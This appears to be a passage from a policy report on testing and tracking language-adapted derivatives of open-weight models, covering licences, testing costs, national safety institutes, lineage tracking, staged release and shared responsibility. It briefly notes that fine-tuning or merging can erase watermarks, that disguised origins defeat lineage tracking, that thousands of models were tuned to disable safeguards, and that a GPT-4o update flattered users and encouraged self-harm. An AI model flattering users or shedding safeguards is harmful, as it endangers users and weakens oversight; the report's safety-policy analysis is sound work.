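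Withdrawing a licence after a bad test result would be even harder under open-source terms. In 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and others in opposing licence-revocation provisions in a different California law, on AI transparency. GitHub argued that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can rely on them. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, circulated a template letter accusing the companies of purposely misunderstanding those licences. Either way, revocation would only make further use unlawful and would not delete existing copies.

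Licences can hinder testing. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some impose terms obstructing their work. A ban on removing safety measures, read literally, would forbid the first step of a worst-case test. A base developer that wants others to test derivatives should at least permit that testing in writing.

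### What a small team would have to pay for

The computing for a basic hazard test is cheap, but expert time is not. Suppose that a team asks 500 open questions under each of the three conditions suggested earlier for measuring uplift through a new language. That produces 1,500 answers. If a specialist needs five minutes to mark each one:

1,500 × 5 minutes = 125 hours

A university group could perhaps find that time, but it would need someone who reads the language and understands the science. It would also need the test questions, which are expensive to write and which developers of the most relevant tests often keep private. Even with the questions, it would lack a threshold for deciding which scores indicate danger.

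However, cost is a weak reason to skip the test for a model trained on pathogen research, because the team chose a kind of data whose effects it cannot judge alone.

### The institutes of Japan, India and Singapore

A public institute could spread these costs over many projects by giving every developer who adapts a model the same questions, pass marks and baseline scores. It could also consult government weapons specialists, whose knowledge is often classified.

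Japan, India and Singapore each have such an institute and teams that adapt foreign models. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, within a government information-technology agency. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Later that year, Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has helped lead joint tests with institutes in other countries. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. Its early work covers subjects such as bias, deepfakes and privacy.

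None of the three appears to have published a dangerous-capability test of a language-adapted derivative. The joint exercises described earlier come closest because they included hacking tasks and many languages. But they were designed to improve testing methods, and they did not compare a derivative with its base model.

The institutes have much of what they would need for such a comparison. They can find speakers of the language and have worked with foreign testers. The Swallow and SEA-LION teams work in publicly funded programmes in the same countries, which would make it easier for the institutes to obtain a list of the added training data. The public funding also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that has paid for a national model may not want its own institute to call the model dangerous.

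It is harder to tell whether the three institutes could draw on classified expertise. Without it, they could still measure refusals and run public hazard tests, which would be enough for most derivatives, but they would need specialists, possibly from another country, to judge whether a high score matters. Open weights help here because a British or American institute could download the derivative and test it on its own machines without revealing its test questions, though it would still need a reader of Thai or Tamil whom it could trust with them.

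Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, which is too many for any institute to test. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem, particularly when testers have to fine-tune each one first. An institute would have to choose which models to test based on the kind of data added, the number of users and the capability of the base model.

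The three institutes also lack the power to block a release, because their governments set them up to advise and do research. California's SB 1047 would have changed little. Its nine-member board, including a weapons expert and someone from the open-source community, would have approved thresholds, audit rules and guidance, but would not have tested models. An institute without legal powers can still persuade a developer to wait, as long as the developer consults it before publishing.

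### What lineage tracking can detect

Tracking starts from the opposite end, with models that are already public. Casper and colleagues describe three technical approaches.

A watermark is a hidden mark that the base developer builds into a model's weights or behaviour. If the mark survives adaptation, anyone who knows how to detect it can identify the base model under a new name. But watermarks often do not survive. Evaluations suggest that fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable, and a national model may go through all three.

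Heritage inference tests whether two models are related without needing a mark. Researchers compare the models' weights and calculate whether they are more alike than independent training would make them. They have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees from weights alone. For a model like Llama3-Preferred-MedSwallow-70B, this could confirm the chain from Llama through Swallow even if nobody had documented it, and so identify the last ancestor that someone had assessed for danger.

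The method works best when each model has a single parent. Casper and colleagues say that merged models remain unaddressed, although merging is increasingly common, and that no method yet exists for measuring how much each parent contributed. SEA-LION's merges would therefore be difficult cases. Distillation is harder still, because the student may have a different design and share no weights with its teacher. Casper and colleagues mention one new method, based on a model's behaviour, that might help. Someone who disguises a model's origin could defeat many of these techniques.

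Scale is another obstacle. Mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and thousands of new models may appear each day. Comparing each new model with only the few dozen most popular base models would take much less computation. This would find most national models, since their makers have no reason to hide where they came from, but it would miss models whose origins are disguised.

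The third approach, proof of training, would let a developer show how it trained a model without revealing the training data. A developer adapting a model could prove, for example, that it had excluded a certain set of pathogen papers. Outside testers usually don't know how a model was changed, and such a proof would let them find out. But producing one for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing power.

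If testers discovered that a base model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, a family tree of models would show which teams to warn. If they found a dangerous derivative, it would show which models descend from it. But even a perfect family tree would not measure danger, because two derivatives of the same base can have identical recorded ancestry when one was trained on news and the other on virology.

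### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a company runs a closed model, every user depends on its servers. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Each download is a complete copy that would keep running even if OpenAI deleted its own files, and any owner could upload it again elsewhere.

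Taking a model down still stops casual users from finding it and warns developers against building on it. But model-sharing sites struggle even to identify models that break their rules. Casper and colleagues note that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. A site could much more easily remove a Tamil model that a university had labelled honestly than one of these, although the university's model might be safer.

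This is why the paper recommends staged release, in which a developer gives a limited group access before publishing the weights. The paper examined documents for ten widely downloaded model families and found no mention of staged release. A developer adapting a public model can still use it, because the adapted weights are not yet public. The developer could offer a medical model to a few hospitals through an online service, let an institute test it, and then publish the weights.

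### Proposals to share responsibility

In their letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face asked the legislature to distribute duties across the development process according to technical feasibility and the effect on users. The principle is sensible, but they did not specify who would have which duties. It would equally support relieving a base developer of tests it cannot perform and giving those tests to an adapting developer that knows what it added.

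Özcan and colleagues propose a more definite division of responsibility for advanced open models. One group, made up of developers, funders and distribution platforms, would build and supply the models. Safety institutes and outside specialists would assess them and set thresholds, while governments would regulate their use and prepare society for misuse. Developers would open a model further only as evidence of its safety accumulated.

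The scheme would give an adapting developer the threshold it now lacks, and would let a small team rely on specialists it could not employ. But base developers, adapting developers and model-sharing sites all belong to the first group, so the scheme does not settle which of them must notice that a derivative has changed enough to need a new assessment, or who must send it to an institute before the weights are public.
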